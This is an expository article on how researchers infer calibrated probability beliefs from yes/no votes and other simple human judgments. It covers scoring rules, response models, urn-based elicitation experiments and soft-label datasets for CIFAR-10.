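# Inferring calibrated beliefs from simple human judgments

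## What a simple judgment can say about a belief

Much of what researchers and companies know about human opinion comes from very short answers, such as a worker's label of "cat" on a photograph or a user's thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply. Developers train chatbots partly on such answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards the outputs people prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual forms: a choice between two replies, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply, or a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early RLHF work collected graded answers on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a binary signal for training.

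The raters who give these answers are often unsure. A rater who thinks a claim is slightly more likely true than false may click the same button as one who has no doubt that it is true. Inferring calibrated beliefs from simple judgments means working back from these clicks to the probabilities behind them.

### Belief, calibration and accuracy

A belief here is the probability that a rater privately assigns to a statement, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A belief of 0.6 means the rater thinks the statement is somewhat more likely to be true than false. A hard label is a single answer with no probability attached. A soft label gives a probability to every possible answer, such as 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "fox". It can come from one rater's report or from pooling many raters' hard labels.

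Probabilities are calibrated when statements given a 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Testing this requires many statements with known answers, because a 70% belief is compatible with either outcome for any single statement.

Calibration differs from accuracy. Suppose that 70 of 100 statements are true, and a rater gives each one a 70% probability of being true. Her probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish the true statements from the false ones. A second rater judges each statement true or false with 99% confidence and is right about 90 of them. He is more accurate than the first rater, but overconfident. The first rater's probabilities lack what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call sharpness, which is how concentrated probabilities are on particular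 outcomes. They give the example of a weather forecast that repeats the historical average for the date, which is calibrated by construction but often not sharp.

### Scores that reward an honest number

If a rater states a probability, something has to give her a reason to state the one she holds. A proper scoring rule does this: it grades stated probabilities in such a way that her expected grade is best when she reports her true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign, so that higher is better. Both conventions are in use.)

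Take a rater with belief b who reports r. By her own lights the statement is true with probability b, in which case she scores (1 − r)², and false with probability 1 − b, in which case she scores r². Her expected score is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The term b(1 − b) comes from her uncertainty and does not depend on r. The term (r − b)² is zero when r = b and positive everywhere else, so reporting anything other than her belief raises her expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule strictly proper when a forecaster's true belief is her unique best report. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters with one such rule, the Brier score, and Metaculus uses another, a logarithmic score.

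A rater can get a good Brier score without being well calibrated, although LessWrong's page on scoring rules treats a lower score as a sign of better calibration. The rater who says 70% every time averages 0.21. The overconfident rater averages about 0.098, less than half as much, because his accuracy more than outweighs his overconfidence. If he had said 90%, he would have averaged 0.09.

Scores that look just as natural can lead raters to give reports that don't show how confident they are. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, considers the absolute gap between report and outcome instead of the squared gap. For a belief b and a report r, the expected gap is b + r(1 − 2b). This is linear in r, so a rater who wants to minimize it should report 1 when her belief is above one half and 0 when it is below. Paying raters for each correct answer also gives them no reason to distinguish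 a 51% belief from a 99% one, even on a form with a slider.

### What a yes leaves out

If the slider is removed and the rater can report only 1 (yes) or 0 (no), still under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 1 − b for a yes and b for a no. Yes is therefore the better answer whenever b is greater than one half. A rater at 51% and a rater at 99% both say yes, so their answers can't be told apart. The same problem recurs in practice with photograph labels. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and less when the answer is predictable. If nine answers in ten are yes, the average answer carries about half a bit. A probability rounded to the nearest tenth can carry up to about three and a half bits.

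The cutoff need not be one half. A moderator who thinks it much worse to remove a harmless post than to leave up a harmful one will want to be far more than 51% sure that a post is harmful before saying "remove". Every yes-or-no decision has a cutoff, set by how bad each mistake is relative to the other. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that the Brier score amounts to the total loss over all cutoffs between 0 and 1, weighted equally. A stated probability therefore determines the person's answer at every cutoff, while a yes gives it at only one, and the researcher may not know which.

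The wording of a question also changes the cutoff for answering yes. Juster (1966), in *The Logic of a Probability Survey*, uses himself as an example. He has no present plans for a family vacation next summer but thinks one very likely. With that same belief, he would probably say yes if asked whether he "expects" to take it, that he doesn't know if asked whether he "intends" to, and no if asked whether he "plans" to. If asked for the chances, he would pick something like nine in ten. Juster also thinks it likely that households differ in the cutoff they apply to the same question.

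### Two response rules

To infer beliefs from answers, a researcher must assume a response rule that links what a rater believes to how she answers. Under threshold answering, she says yes when her belief b exceeds a cutoff, here one half. Under probability matching, she says yes with probability b.

Matching seems perverse, since the rater sometimes gives the answer she thinks less likely. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) calculate that if one option pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, always choosing the better one succeeds 70% of the time and matching only 58%. In their experiments, adults chose between shapes for small payments over 240 rounds. They began close to matching, picking the better shape about 70% of the time in the first rounds. That share then rose, and it rose faster with three shapes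 than with two. One explanation for the early matching is that people keep looking for a pattern in a random sequence. If so, the result is weak evidence about someone who judges a claim only once.

Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested which rule people follow by showing them exactly the same item twice. Someone who matches and whose belief is close to 50% will repeat her answer only about half the time, whereas someone who applies a threshold can be unsure and still answer consistently. Three practised observers, looking for faint spots in visual noise, were more consistent than matching allows. For 21 novices, pure matching fitted the results poorly, but matching combined with some extra perceptual noise remained possible. Murray and colleagues suggest that matching is more likely where people perceive an item clearly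 but its meaning is ambiguous. Judging a chatbot's reply is closer to that than to spotting a faint dot, so the experiment does not show which rule most raters of AI outputs follow.

Raters also make mistakes. If a rater applies a threshold with some random error, the share of yes answers rises gradually with belief, as in the logistic choice model used for pairwise comparisons. Inattention makes this rise less steep. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who attends to an item with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. When she attends, she gives a particular answer with probability p, so the overall chance of that answer is ηp + (1 − η)/2. If p is 0.9 and η is 0.8, the chance is 0.82. A fully attentive rater with p at 0.82 would give that answer equally often, so the share of answers alone isn't enough to determine p.

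### Ten raters

A small example shows how much hangs on the response rule. Ten raters judge one statement, each answering once.

| Beliefs of the ten raters | Mean belief | Yes votes, threshold answering | Yes votes expected, matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.6 | 0.60 | 100% | 60% |
| Five at 0.9, five at 0.3 | 0.60 | 50% | 60% |
| Six at 0.51, four at 0.01 | 0.31 | 60% | 31% |
| Six at 0.99, four at 0.49 | 0.79 | 60% | 79% |

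If raters match, meaning each says yes with probability equal to their belief, the vote share (the fraction who say yes) estimates their mean belief. With only ten raters the estimate is rough. If all ten hold a belief of 0.6, the share will typically miss 60% by about 15 percentage points. However many raters take part, one answer from each cannot distinguish a group that agrees on 0.6 from a group split evenly between 0.9 and 0.3.

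If the raters apply a threshold, the vote share measures the fraction of them whose belief is above one half, not their mean belief. Two groups with the same mean belief can produce vote shares of 100% and 50%, and two groups with the same 60% vote share can have mean beliefs of 0.31 and 0.79.

*The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) shows how yes/no answers limit what the mean belief can be. A rater who says yes holds a belief of at least 0.5, and one who says no holds a belief of at most 0.5. If a share v of raters say yes, the mean belief must lie between v/2 and v/2 + 1/2. For a 60% vote, the range is 0.3 to 0.8. More raters will not narrow the range, which is always half the scale wide, whereas stated probabilities would identify the mean exactly. In Manski's starkest case, everyone in a population has a 51% chance of doing something. Each person's best prediction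 is that they will do it, so all of them say yes, but only about half do it.

The range depends on the threshold assumption. Manski tested that assumption together with a second one, that people's beliefs about their own future are calibrated, using a survey of the American high school class of 1972. Of the young men who said in autumn 1973 that they expected to be working a year later, 80% were; of those who did not expect to, 42% were. Both figures fit the assumptions, which predict a rate above 50% for the first group and below 50% for the second. But of the 1,929 men who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses, only 16% were doing so. Calibrated people who say yes only above 50% could not have produced that figure unless some shock affected them all, and Manski saw no obvious candidate. Either their beliefs were badly calibrated or many said yes at a much lower cutoff, and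 yes/no data cannot show which.

### Whose probability

In work of this kind, "the probability" can mean a single rater's belief, the distribution of beliefs across raters, or the probability that the statement is true. A good estimate of one may be a poor estimate of another.

An even split among raters might mean that everyone is torn, or that half are sure of one answer and half of the other. The vote share is the same in both cases. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) distinguishes them by treating each rater's confidence and the disagreement between raters as separate sources of uncertainty.

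Vote share differs even more from the probability that a statement is true. Suppose that ten raters are each right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the statement was initially as likely to be true as false. If seven say yes and three say no, the vote share is 70%, but the probability that the statement is true is about 97%, because each of the four surplus yes votes multiplies the odds by 7/3. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found this underconfidence in real data. Across 39 sets of human labels, the vote share for the winning answer differed from the actual rate of correct answers by about 12 percentage points on average, and was usually too low. They also proved that, with independent errors, vote share becomes calibrated as the crowd grows only if the raters' average accuracy approaches 100%. Methods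 that model rater error were instead overconfident. Shared mistakes would have that effect, because ten people misled by the same source provide far less evidence than ten independent judges.

Some questions, such as whether a remark is polite, may have no answer beyond what people think. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where even experts persistently disagree, the distribution of their labels is the ground truth. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) describes the problem this creates for calibration tests. If 60% of people call a remark polite, a model that gives "polite" a probability of 60% matches their judgments exactly, but a test against the majority answer will count it as underconfident. The argument is persuasive for politeness but does not apply to factual claims, because a large majority can be wrong about them.

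### Why not ask for the number

Most of these difficulties would shrink if raters stated their probabilities, but simple judgments persist partly because they are quick. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 raters took just under a minute on average to judge an AI conversation, and about five more minutes to explain their reasons aloud. Stating a probability should take less time than a spoken explanation, but it requires preparation. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), researchers asked 328 people to rate likelihoods from 0 to 100 and gave them a guide to the scale and five practice items with feedback. Budgets matter too, since Lambert puts the cost of serious preference collection at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

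Researchers also doubt that people handle numbers well. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) cites evidence that people show little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when they must produce numerical ranges. Juster, however, reported that census interviewers who had tried both probability and intentions surveys found almost uniformly that respondents had less trouble with probabilities, and Manski questioned whether the opposite view had any empirical basis.

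As a compromise, Pavlovic and colleagues had raters answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit that an image might show. In one version of the resulting soft labels, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes", a weight that the researchers chose and the raters did not report. Manski had already pointed out that a middle category helps only if the researcher knows at what probabilities people start and stop using it.

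## Stated probabilities and simple bets in urn experiments

A researcher normally sees only the probability a person states, so she can't compare it with the belief behind it. Urn experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same belief. The experimenter shows participants a red urn and a blue urn, tells them that a random draw has, say, an 8 in 10 chance of picking the red one, and asks how likely red is. Anyone who has followed the instructions should answer 80%. The task is deliberately trivial, because if a payment scheme makes people misreport a number they have just read, there is little reason to trust the scheme for measuring beliefs that nobody can check.

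### Paying in chances of winning

The Brier score rewards honesty only if raters aim to maximize their average score. Suppose a researcher pays one dollar minus the squared gap between report and outcome. A rater with a belief of 0.8 who reports 0.8 earns 84 cents on average, but only 36 cents if the event doesn't happen. If she reports 0.5, she gets 75 cents for certain. *Belief elicitation and learning* (Holt, 2026) describes this as the basic problem with such payments, because a risk-averse person can remove the risk by giving every outcome the same probability.

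The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui (2013) introduced in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. A report q wins the prize with chance 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. The rater either wins the prize or gets nothing, so her attitude to risk drops out, and all she should want is the highest overall chance of winning. For a rater with belief b that chance is

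b[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − b)(1 − q²) = 1 − b(1 − b) − (q − b)².

This is one minus her expected Brier score, so it is highest when q = b. The table gives the odds for several reports, and the last column gives the overall chance for someone whose true belief is 0.8.

| Report on red | Wins if red | Wins if blue | Overall chance at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
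| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting truthfully gives the best chance of winning the prize, but only by a small margin. A report that is ten percentage points off lowers that chance by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents when the prize is $8.

A researcher can run the rule without showing raters any squared terms. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the rater wins when her report, q, is above the smaller number; if it doesn't, she wins when q is below the larger one. She loses if both draws land above q when the event happens, which has probability (1 − q)², or if both land below q when it doesn't, which has probability q². These probabilities give exactly the odds in the table.

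### What students reported

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on University of Pittsburgh students, with about 60 in each group. Each student completed ten rounds. In each round, the screen showed the chance that the red urn had been chosen (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and the student set a slider to her own estimate. She then saw the colour of a ball from the chosen urn and gave a new estimate, and did the same after a second ball. Two of her thirty estimates counted for payment, so a ten-point error on any one estimate cost her about half a cent on average.

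The instructions told every student that an accurate report gave her the best chance of winning. What else students learned about the payment varied by group. Some saw the winning odds for each position of the slider, and some of these also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and any report. Others read a short description of the two random draws, without figures. Another group saw no odds in advance but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned, and one group saw no odds at all. The next table shows the percentage of first estimates that differed from the announced chance. Its last two columns split the errors made when the announced chance was not 50%, leaving out a few that crossed the 50% mark.

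| What students knew | All chances | At 50% | At other chances | Too close to 50% | Too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full odds | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Full odds and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Odds as feedback, last two rounds | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |
| Description without figures | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| No odds | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

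Showing students the odds nearly doubled their errors. Half the students who saw no odds reported the announced chance correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw the full odds. With full odds, wrong reports missed by about 17 points on average, which is too much to be slips of the slider. Some students explained their reports afterwards. One had noticed that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn it was, and mostly reported 50%.

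The strongest evidence for a pull towards the centre is that reports too close to 50% fell from 28.3% with full odds to 5.8% with no odds. In the feedback group, the error rate began at 21.7%, the same as with no odds, and rose to 34.2% as students learned how the payment worked. Danz and colleagues interpret this as growing centre bias, but in their figures most of the late errors away from 50% went towards 0% or 100%. The feedback group therefore supports the claim that learning the odds causes errors, but it is weak evidence of a pull towards the centre.

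### Why the odds mislead

Some of the errors come from arithmetic, because to see that an honest answer gives the best chance of winning, a student has to combine the chance of each urn with the chance of winning under it. When the calculator did this, the lean towards 50% disappeared, but many errors remained. By comparing the groups, Danz and colleagues estimate that about 38% of the errors at chances other than 50% came from the task itself, 25% from the arithmetic and 37% from something else about the incentives.

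That remainder may reflect a preference for balance. In a separate test that didn't mention beliefs, 162 people chose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, with odds like those in the first table, and the instructions gave the chance that the red ticket would count. When that chance was 20%, 51% of people picked a pair with more even odds than the best pair. When it was 30%, 38% did. Most people missed the best pair in both versions, but nobody had told them there was a right answer, and the neighbouring pairs were only a percentage point worse.

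A different scoring rule would not remove the temptation to shade reports towards the centre. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, shows that every proper scoring rule has the same trade-off near the honest report. A rater with belief b who shades slightly towards the centre gains b/(1 − b) points on the less likely outcome for each point she loses on the likelier one. At 0.8 she gains four points for each point lost, and at 0.99 she gains 99. The trade is fair on average, because the larger gain comes proportionally less often, but it looks favourable. Healy also shows that researchers can't simply make the penalty steeper, because a chance of winning has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits a rule's total steepness. The binarized quadratic rule spreads this steepness evenly over all beliefs, and any other rule of the kind must be flatter somewhere.

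The older version of the rule, which pays the score itself, has the same weakness. Danz and colleagues tested it online and found that, when the chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were wrong if participants saw the odds and 25.6% were wrong if they didn't.

### Beliefs that people have to form

Students who see no odds may repeat an announced number correctly just because copying is the obvious thing to do, which would tell us little about opinions. The estimates made after each ball are a better test because students had to work them out. Almost nobody produced the exact answer, so Danz and colleagues counted estimates more than 15 points away from it. These made up 33% of estimates from students shown full odds, compared with 25–28% in most of the other groups. The groups differed more in how often they reported exactly 50%. When the correct answer was well away from 50% but not extreme,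 11.6% of students with full odds gave 50% anyway, compared with 2.9% of those with none.

They also tested beliefs that had no announced answer. Students added up two-digit numbers, competed in tournaments of four, and then gave the probability that they had come first. When the odds were hidden, men put their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When the odds were shown, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher with only the second group would have concluded that men were no more confident than women. But the difference between the two gaps is 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so this experiment is fairly weak evidence by itself.

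In the original 2007 study, Niederle and Vesterlund asked a much simpler question. They offered students $1 for correctly guessing their rank. The answers could not show how sure any student was, but they did show that men were more confident than women, as did the version that hid the odds.

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the centre bias. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but the result could still be due to an unusual set of students. A new sample might have ruled that out. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to have 140 conference participants predict lottery results under the same two conditions, with and without odds, but ended up with eight.

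### Plain asking, online

Online raters are more like the people who label data than laboratory students are. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared three ways of asking online raters about known chances: the binarized scoring rule, a plain question with no reward for accuracy, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism (BDM). In BDM, the rater reports a probability q, and the computer then draws a random number r. If r is below q, she wins a prize if the event happens. If r is above q, she wins the prize with probability r.

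Both payment schemes took raters longer than plain asking. The binarized rule also produced systematically larger errors, and BDM did worse too, but by less. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* (190researchblog), a summary from the authors' research network, adds that raters who were good with probabilities made fewer errors under BDM, while the binarized rule did badly at every skill level. An earlier comparison, Burdea and Woon's *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy for known chances. A flat fee was the fastest method, and BDM was the hardest to understand.

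For known chances, then, a researcher loses nothing by just asking. This may not hold for every kind of belief. A rater who has read "8 in 10" only has to repeat it and has no reason to lie, but one who judges a long argument might work harder for a reward. Danz and colleagues cite several older studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. Their own best results came from students who knew that money was at stake and took the researcher's word that honesty paid. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this solution because incentives are supposed to work through people's understanding of them.

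### A bet against a known chance

They suggest asking for less. If a theory depends only on whether someone's belief exceeds 30%, the researcher can ask just that.

In a simple bet, the rater chooses between winning a prize if an event happens and winning the same prize with a known chance r. If she bets on the event, her belief that it will happen is above r, and if she takes the known chance, it is below. By Healy's definition, a person has a belief of 0.6 if she is indifferent between winning the prize if the event happens and winning it with a 60% chance. Because both options offer the same prize, the rater's attitude to risk doesn't affect her choice.

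Her answer is as simple as a yes or no, but the researcher now knows the cutoff, because the offer fixes the number at which an honest rater switches. In Juster's vacation example, by contrast, the cutoff shifted with the wording of the question.

A wrong choice can also lower the rater's chance of winning more than a misreport under the binarized rule would. If a rater with a belief of 0.8 is offered r = 0.5 and picks the known chance, her chance of winning falls by 30 percentage points, whereas reporting 50% under the binarized rule would lower it by 9. The loss equals the distance between belief and offer, so it is almost nothing when the two are close, which is where raters will make most of their mistakes.

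One choice shows only whether a belief is above or below r. To measure the belief more precisely, the researcher can use a price list, which repeats the choice in many rows with r rising from 0% to 100%. The computer picks one row at random and pays according to the rater's choice in it. Someone with a belief of 60% should bet on the event in every row where r is below 60% and take the known chance in every row where r is above it. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy advises letting the rater type in her switching point and having the computer fill in the rows. This version of the list is the same as BDM.

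A misreport lowers the rater's chance of winning exactly half as much under the list as under the binarized rule. If her belief is b and she reports q, she gets the worse option in every row between the two, which lowers her overall chance by (q − b)²/2. With a belief of 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers it by half a percentage point. The argument for the list is that it requires less reasoning from the rater, who only has to pick the option she prefers in each row and never has to average over the two urns. Healy's *Explaining the BDM* shows that honesty is then her best policy, provided she never chooses a plainly worse gamble.

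It is less certain whether this helps in practice. Healy cites Holt and Smith's 2016 experiments as evidence that lists work. Danz and colleagues note that the scoring rule in those experiments came with a table of payoffs, while the list-based method did not spell out the effect of a small change in the report. Some of the list's advantage may therefore come from not showing people the odds. In the online comparison, BDM was still less accurate than simply asking people.

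The economist Edi Karni proposed another form of the same bet, known as the clock. The rater starts with the event bet while the known chance r climbs from zero, and she drops out when she would rather have r. If the clock reaches a secret, randomly drawn stopping point first, she keeps the event bet. If she drops out first, she gets the prize with a probability equal to the stopping point. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (Hao and Houser, 2012) compared the clock with Karni's "declarative" version, in which raters simply state the number. The clock recovered beliefs more accurately when enough participants were naive about the incentives. However, if a rater is still in when the clock stops, researchers learn only that her belief is above that point.

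### Five questions or one

Repeatedly halving the range is much quicker than asking about a hundred rows. The researcher first offers r = 0.5 and then moves to the middle of the remaining range. A rater with a belief of 0.6 bets on the event at 0.5, takes the known chance at 0.75 and 0.625, then bets on the event at 0.5625 and 0.59375. These five answers place her belief between 0.594 and 0.625. Five halvings divide the scale into 32 ranges, each about 3 percentage points wide.

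If the researcher pays for one of the five choices at random, a rater who sees how the offers move can profit from lying, because taking the event makes the next offer better. In the example, honest answers give an average winning chance of 63.5%. If the rater instead takes the event at 0.75, against her own preference, the next offer is 0.875. She accepts it and the two that follow, 0.8125 and 0.78125. Her average chance rises to 73.4%, and the researcher records a belief of about 0.77 instead of 0.6.

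The remedy is to stop the rater's answers from changing what she might win. The researcher can draw the paying r in advance, seal it, and use the answers only to work out which option the rater would want at that r. If r falls inside the last narrow range, the researcher can ask her directly. Alternatively, the researcher can choose all five offers before the rater sees any of them. Fixed offers are easier to explain, but most of them land far from the rater's belief. Five offers drawn at random leave a belief of 0.6 in a range about 32 points wide on average, and five evenly spaced offers leave it in a range about 17 points wide. However, a mistake on a fixed offer spoils only that answer, while a mistake on the first question of a halving procedure sends all the later questions to the wrong half of the scale.

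To estimate the average belief of a group, the researcher needs to ask each rater only one question. She draws r separately for each rater, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A rater with belief b takes the event whenever r is below b, which happens with probability b. The expected share of raters who take the event is therefore the group's mean belief.

Random offers make people who answer by threshold look like people who match probabilities. Five raters at 0.9 and five at 0.3 would split evenly on an ordinary yes-or-no question. With random offers, 60% of them should bet on the event, which matches their mean belief. Manski showed that plain yes-or-no answers place the mean belief only within a range half the scale wide. With random offers, that range shrinks to a single number as raters are added.

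The answers can also show how beliefs are distributed, not just their mean. Among raters who saw an offer near 0.45, the share who took the event estimates the fraction of the group with beliefs above 0.45. That would be everyone in a group that agrees on 0.6, but only half of a group split evenly between 0.9 and 0.3, though both groups have the same mean. With enough raters, the shares at different offers give the whole distribution of beliefs. The method can't give any single rater's belief, because each rater reveals only whether their belief is above or below one offer.

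Its main drawback is that it needs many raters. Each answer is a 0 or a 1, so at a mean belief of 0.6 its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whatever the spread of beliefs in the group. Getting the standard error of the mean down to 5 percentage points therefore takes 0.24 / 0.05² = 96 answers. If raters stated their beliefs exactly, and those beliefs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance would be 0.04 and 16 raters would be enough.

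The six-to-one ratio depends on how the researcher chooses the offers. Dealing out evenly spaced offers in random order, instead of drawing each one independently, removes part of the noise. For beliefs spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.95, which have about the same mean and spread as in the example, I calculate that this method requires roughly 47 raters.

Stated probabilities may be precise but biased. Danz and colleagues estimate from their urn data that when the announced chance was 20% or 80%, reports moved about 29% of the way towards 50%. If everyone in a group believed 0.8, their average report would then be about 0.71, and adding raters would not close the gap. At a mean belief of 0.6, the same bias would lower the average report by only about 3 percentage points.

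Random offers have a similar weakness if some raters don't pay attention. If a fifth of them flip a coin, only 74% of raters choose the event when the mean belief is 0.8. Here the researcher can at least estimate how many raters are guessing from how often they choose a 1% chance over the event, or an uncertain event over a 99% chance, since hardly anyone should do either. All these bets also need an outcome to settle them. Many judgments of AI outputs never get one, so paying raters for those judgments requires other methods.

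### Multiple-choice answers

A multiple-choice question with options such as "unlikely", "about even" and "likely" can measure a belief more precisely than a single bet, but less precisely than a number on a slider. In *Eliciting Truthful Answers to Multiple-Choice Questions* (2009), Nicolas Lambert and Yoav Shoham worked out when a payment exists that makes the honest option the best one. Each option covers a set of beliefs, and these sets must form a power diagram. In a power diagram, each option has a point in the space of possible beliefs, each point has a weight, and each belief belongs to the option with the smallest squared distance minus weight.

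For a yes-or-no event, beliefs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the condition is simply that each option must cover a single interval. This is because an option pays A if the event happens and B if it doesn't, so a rater with belief b expects bA + (1 − b)B, which is a straight line when plotted against b. If one option's line is above another's at two different beliefs, it is also above it everywhere in between. An option that is best at 0.05 and at 0.95 must therefore be best at 0.5 too.

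This rules out "sure or unsure" as a question on its own. "Sure" would have to be the best answer for probabilities near 0 and near 1 but not for those in the middle, and no payment that depends only on the answer and the outcome can make it so. Splitting "sure" into "sure it's true" and "sure it's false" solves the problem.

Healy gives a payment rule that rewards honest answers when a rater chooses among "unlikely", "even" and "likely". "Likely" wins the prize if the event happens, "unlikely" wins it if the event doesn't happen, and "even" wins it with a 75% chance regardless of the event. A rater therefore has the best chance of winning if she says "likely" when her belief is above 0.75, "unlikely" when it is below 0.25 and "even" in between. If the researcher lowers the middle option's chance to two thirds, the cutoffs move to one third and two thirds. Adding more options narrows the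 intervals, and with enough of them the payment rule becomes a scoring rule for exact probabilities, which penalizes small errors only slightly.

A payment of this kind also answers Manski's objection to a middle category, because it sets the probabilities at which raters who understand the offer start and stop choosing that category. Without the payment, raters interpret the label "unsure" in their own ways.

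## Quick votes and stated probabilities for photograph labels

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small, blurry photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object or animal, such as a frog, a truck or an airplane. Two research groups have collected soft labels for its test images. One asked roughly 51 people per image for a quick vote, and the other asked roughly six people per image for probabilities.

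### How the two groups collected labels

Joshua Peterson's group released the first set, CIFAR-10H, in 2019. Each rater picked one of the ten categories, and an image's soft label is the share of votes each category received. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, object that vote shares can hide doubt, because under threshold answering, raters who all only slightly favour "deer" will vote for it unanimously.

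For their own set, CIFAR-10S, Collins and colleagues recruited 248 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Raters named the most probable category for each image and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could add a second category with its own probability, and they ticked any categories that the image definitely did not show. Collins and colleagues limited raters to two probable categories because about 77% of the images in CIFAR-10H had votes for only two categories.

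Each rater judged 25 different images, which produced 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 images. These were the 886 images that had most divided the CIFAR-10H raters, plus 114 clear cases mixed in for variety.

The raters' answers were often incomplete, so the researchers had to fill in the rest. Suppose a rater gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%. The missing 10% could be split equally among the other eight categories, or only among those she has not ruled out. The main version of CIFAR-10S uses the second method. Some raters gave 100% to their top categories but didn't rule out all the others, so the researchers moved a little probability to the remaining categories, choosing the amount that worked best in training. Part of each soft label may therefore be the researchers' guess rather than the rater's belief.

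The instructions also asked raters to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond. A rater who wrote 70% for "truck" may have meant that she was 70% sure, or that she expected about 70 of the 100 to choose that label. If raters were predicting votes, their answers would naturally resemble CIFAR-10H, which consists of votes.

The two sets of labels are only moderately similar. Collins and colleagues compared the labels' entropy, or how widely each soft label spreads its probability, and found a correlation of 0.60, so entropy in one set accounts for only about a third of its variation in the other. The correlation might have been higher with more raters or a more ordinary mix of images. CIFAR-10S raters put the original CIFAR-10 label first about 84% of the time. CIFAR-10H raters chose it 95% of the time, but their images included many easier ones.

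Raters' answers were fairly stable within a session. Each rater saw two images twice, and about 7% of people changed their top category. The rest changed the probability they gave that category by 6% on average, although some may have remembered their first answer.

### Training image models on each set

To see whether the labels were useful, Collins and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on 7,000 of the photographs. Of these photographs, 900 had soft labels and the other 6,100 kept their original hard labels. The table shows how the models performed when evaluated against the CIFAR-10H labels of 3,000 other images. Lower scores are better in every column.

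Cross-entropy is a logarithmic score that penalizes a model for giving low probability to categories that many people chose. The calibration error compares the model's confidence in its answers with how often those answers match the raters' top category. The last column measures robustness as the model's loss after an attacker slightly alters the pixels to mislead it.

| Labels on the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss under attack |
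|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 | 15.5 |
| Equal probability for every category | 1.60 | 0.203 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10H, pooled | 1.33 | 0.201 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10S, pooled | 1.37 | 0.203 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10H, one rater at a time | 1.29 | 0.194 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10S, one rater at a time | 1.28 | 0.184 | 8.4 |

Six raters who stated probabilities were about as useful as 51 who voted. In the last two rows, each training step used the label of one randomly chosen rater instead of the average. Collins and colleagues call the advantage of CIFAR-10S in this setting substantial, but the 95% intervals for the two sets overlap on every measure. Neither set was clearly better in tests against 100 held-out CIFAR-10S labels, either.

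Stated probabilities were clearly better than votes only when each image had very few raters. With one rater per image, a vote is a hard label, and the loss under attack was 19.2 for votes and 12.6 for stated probabilities. With two raters, the losses were 14.2 and 11.6.

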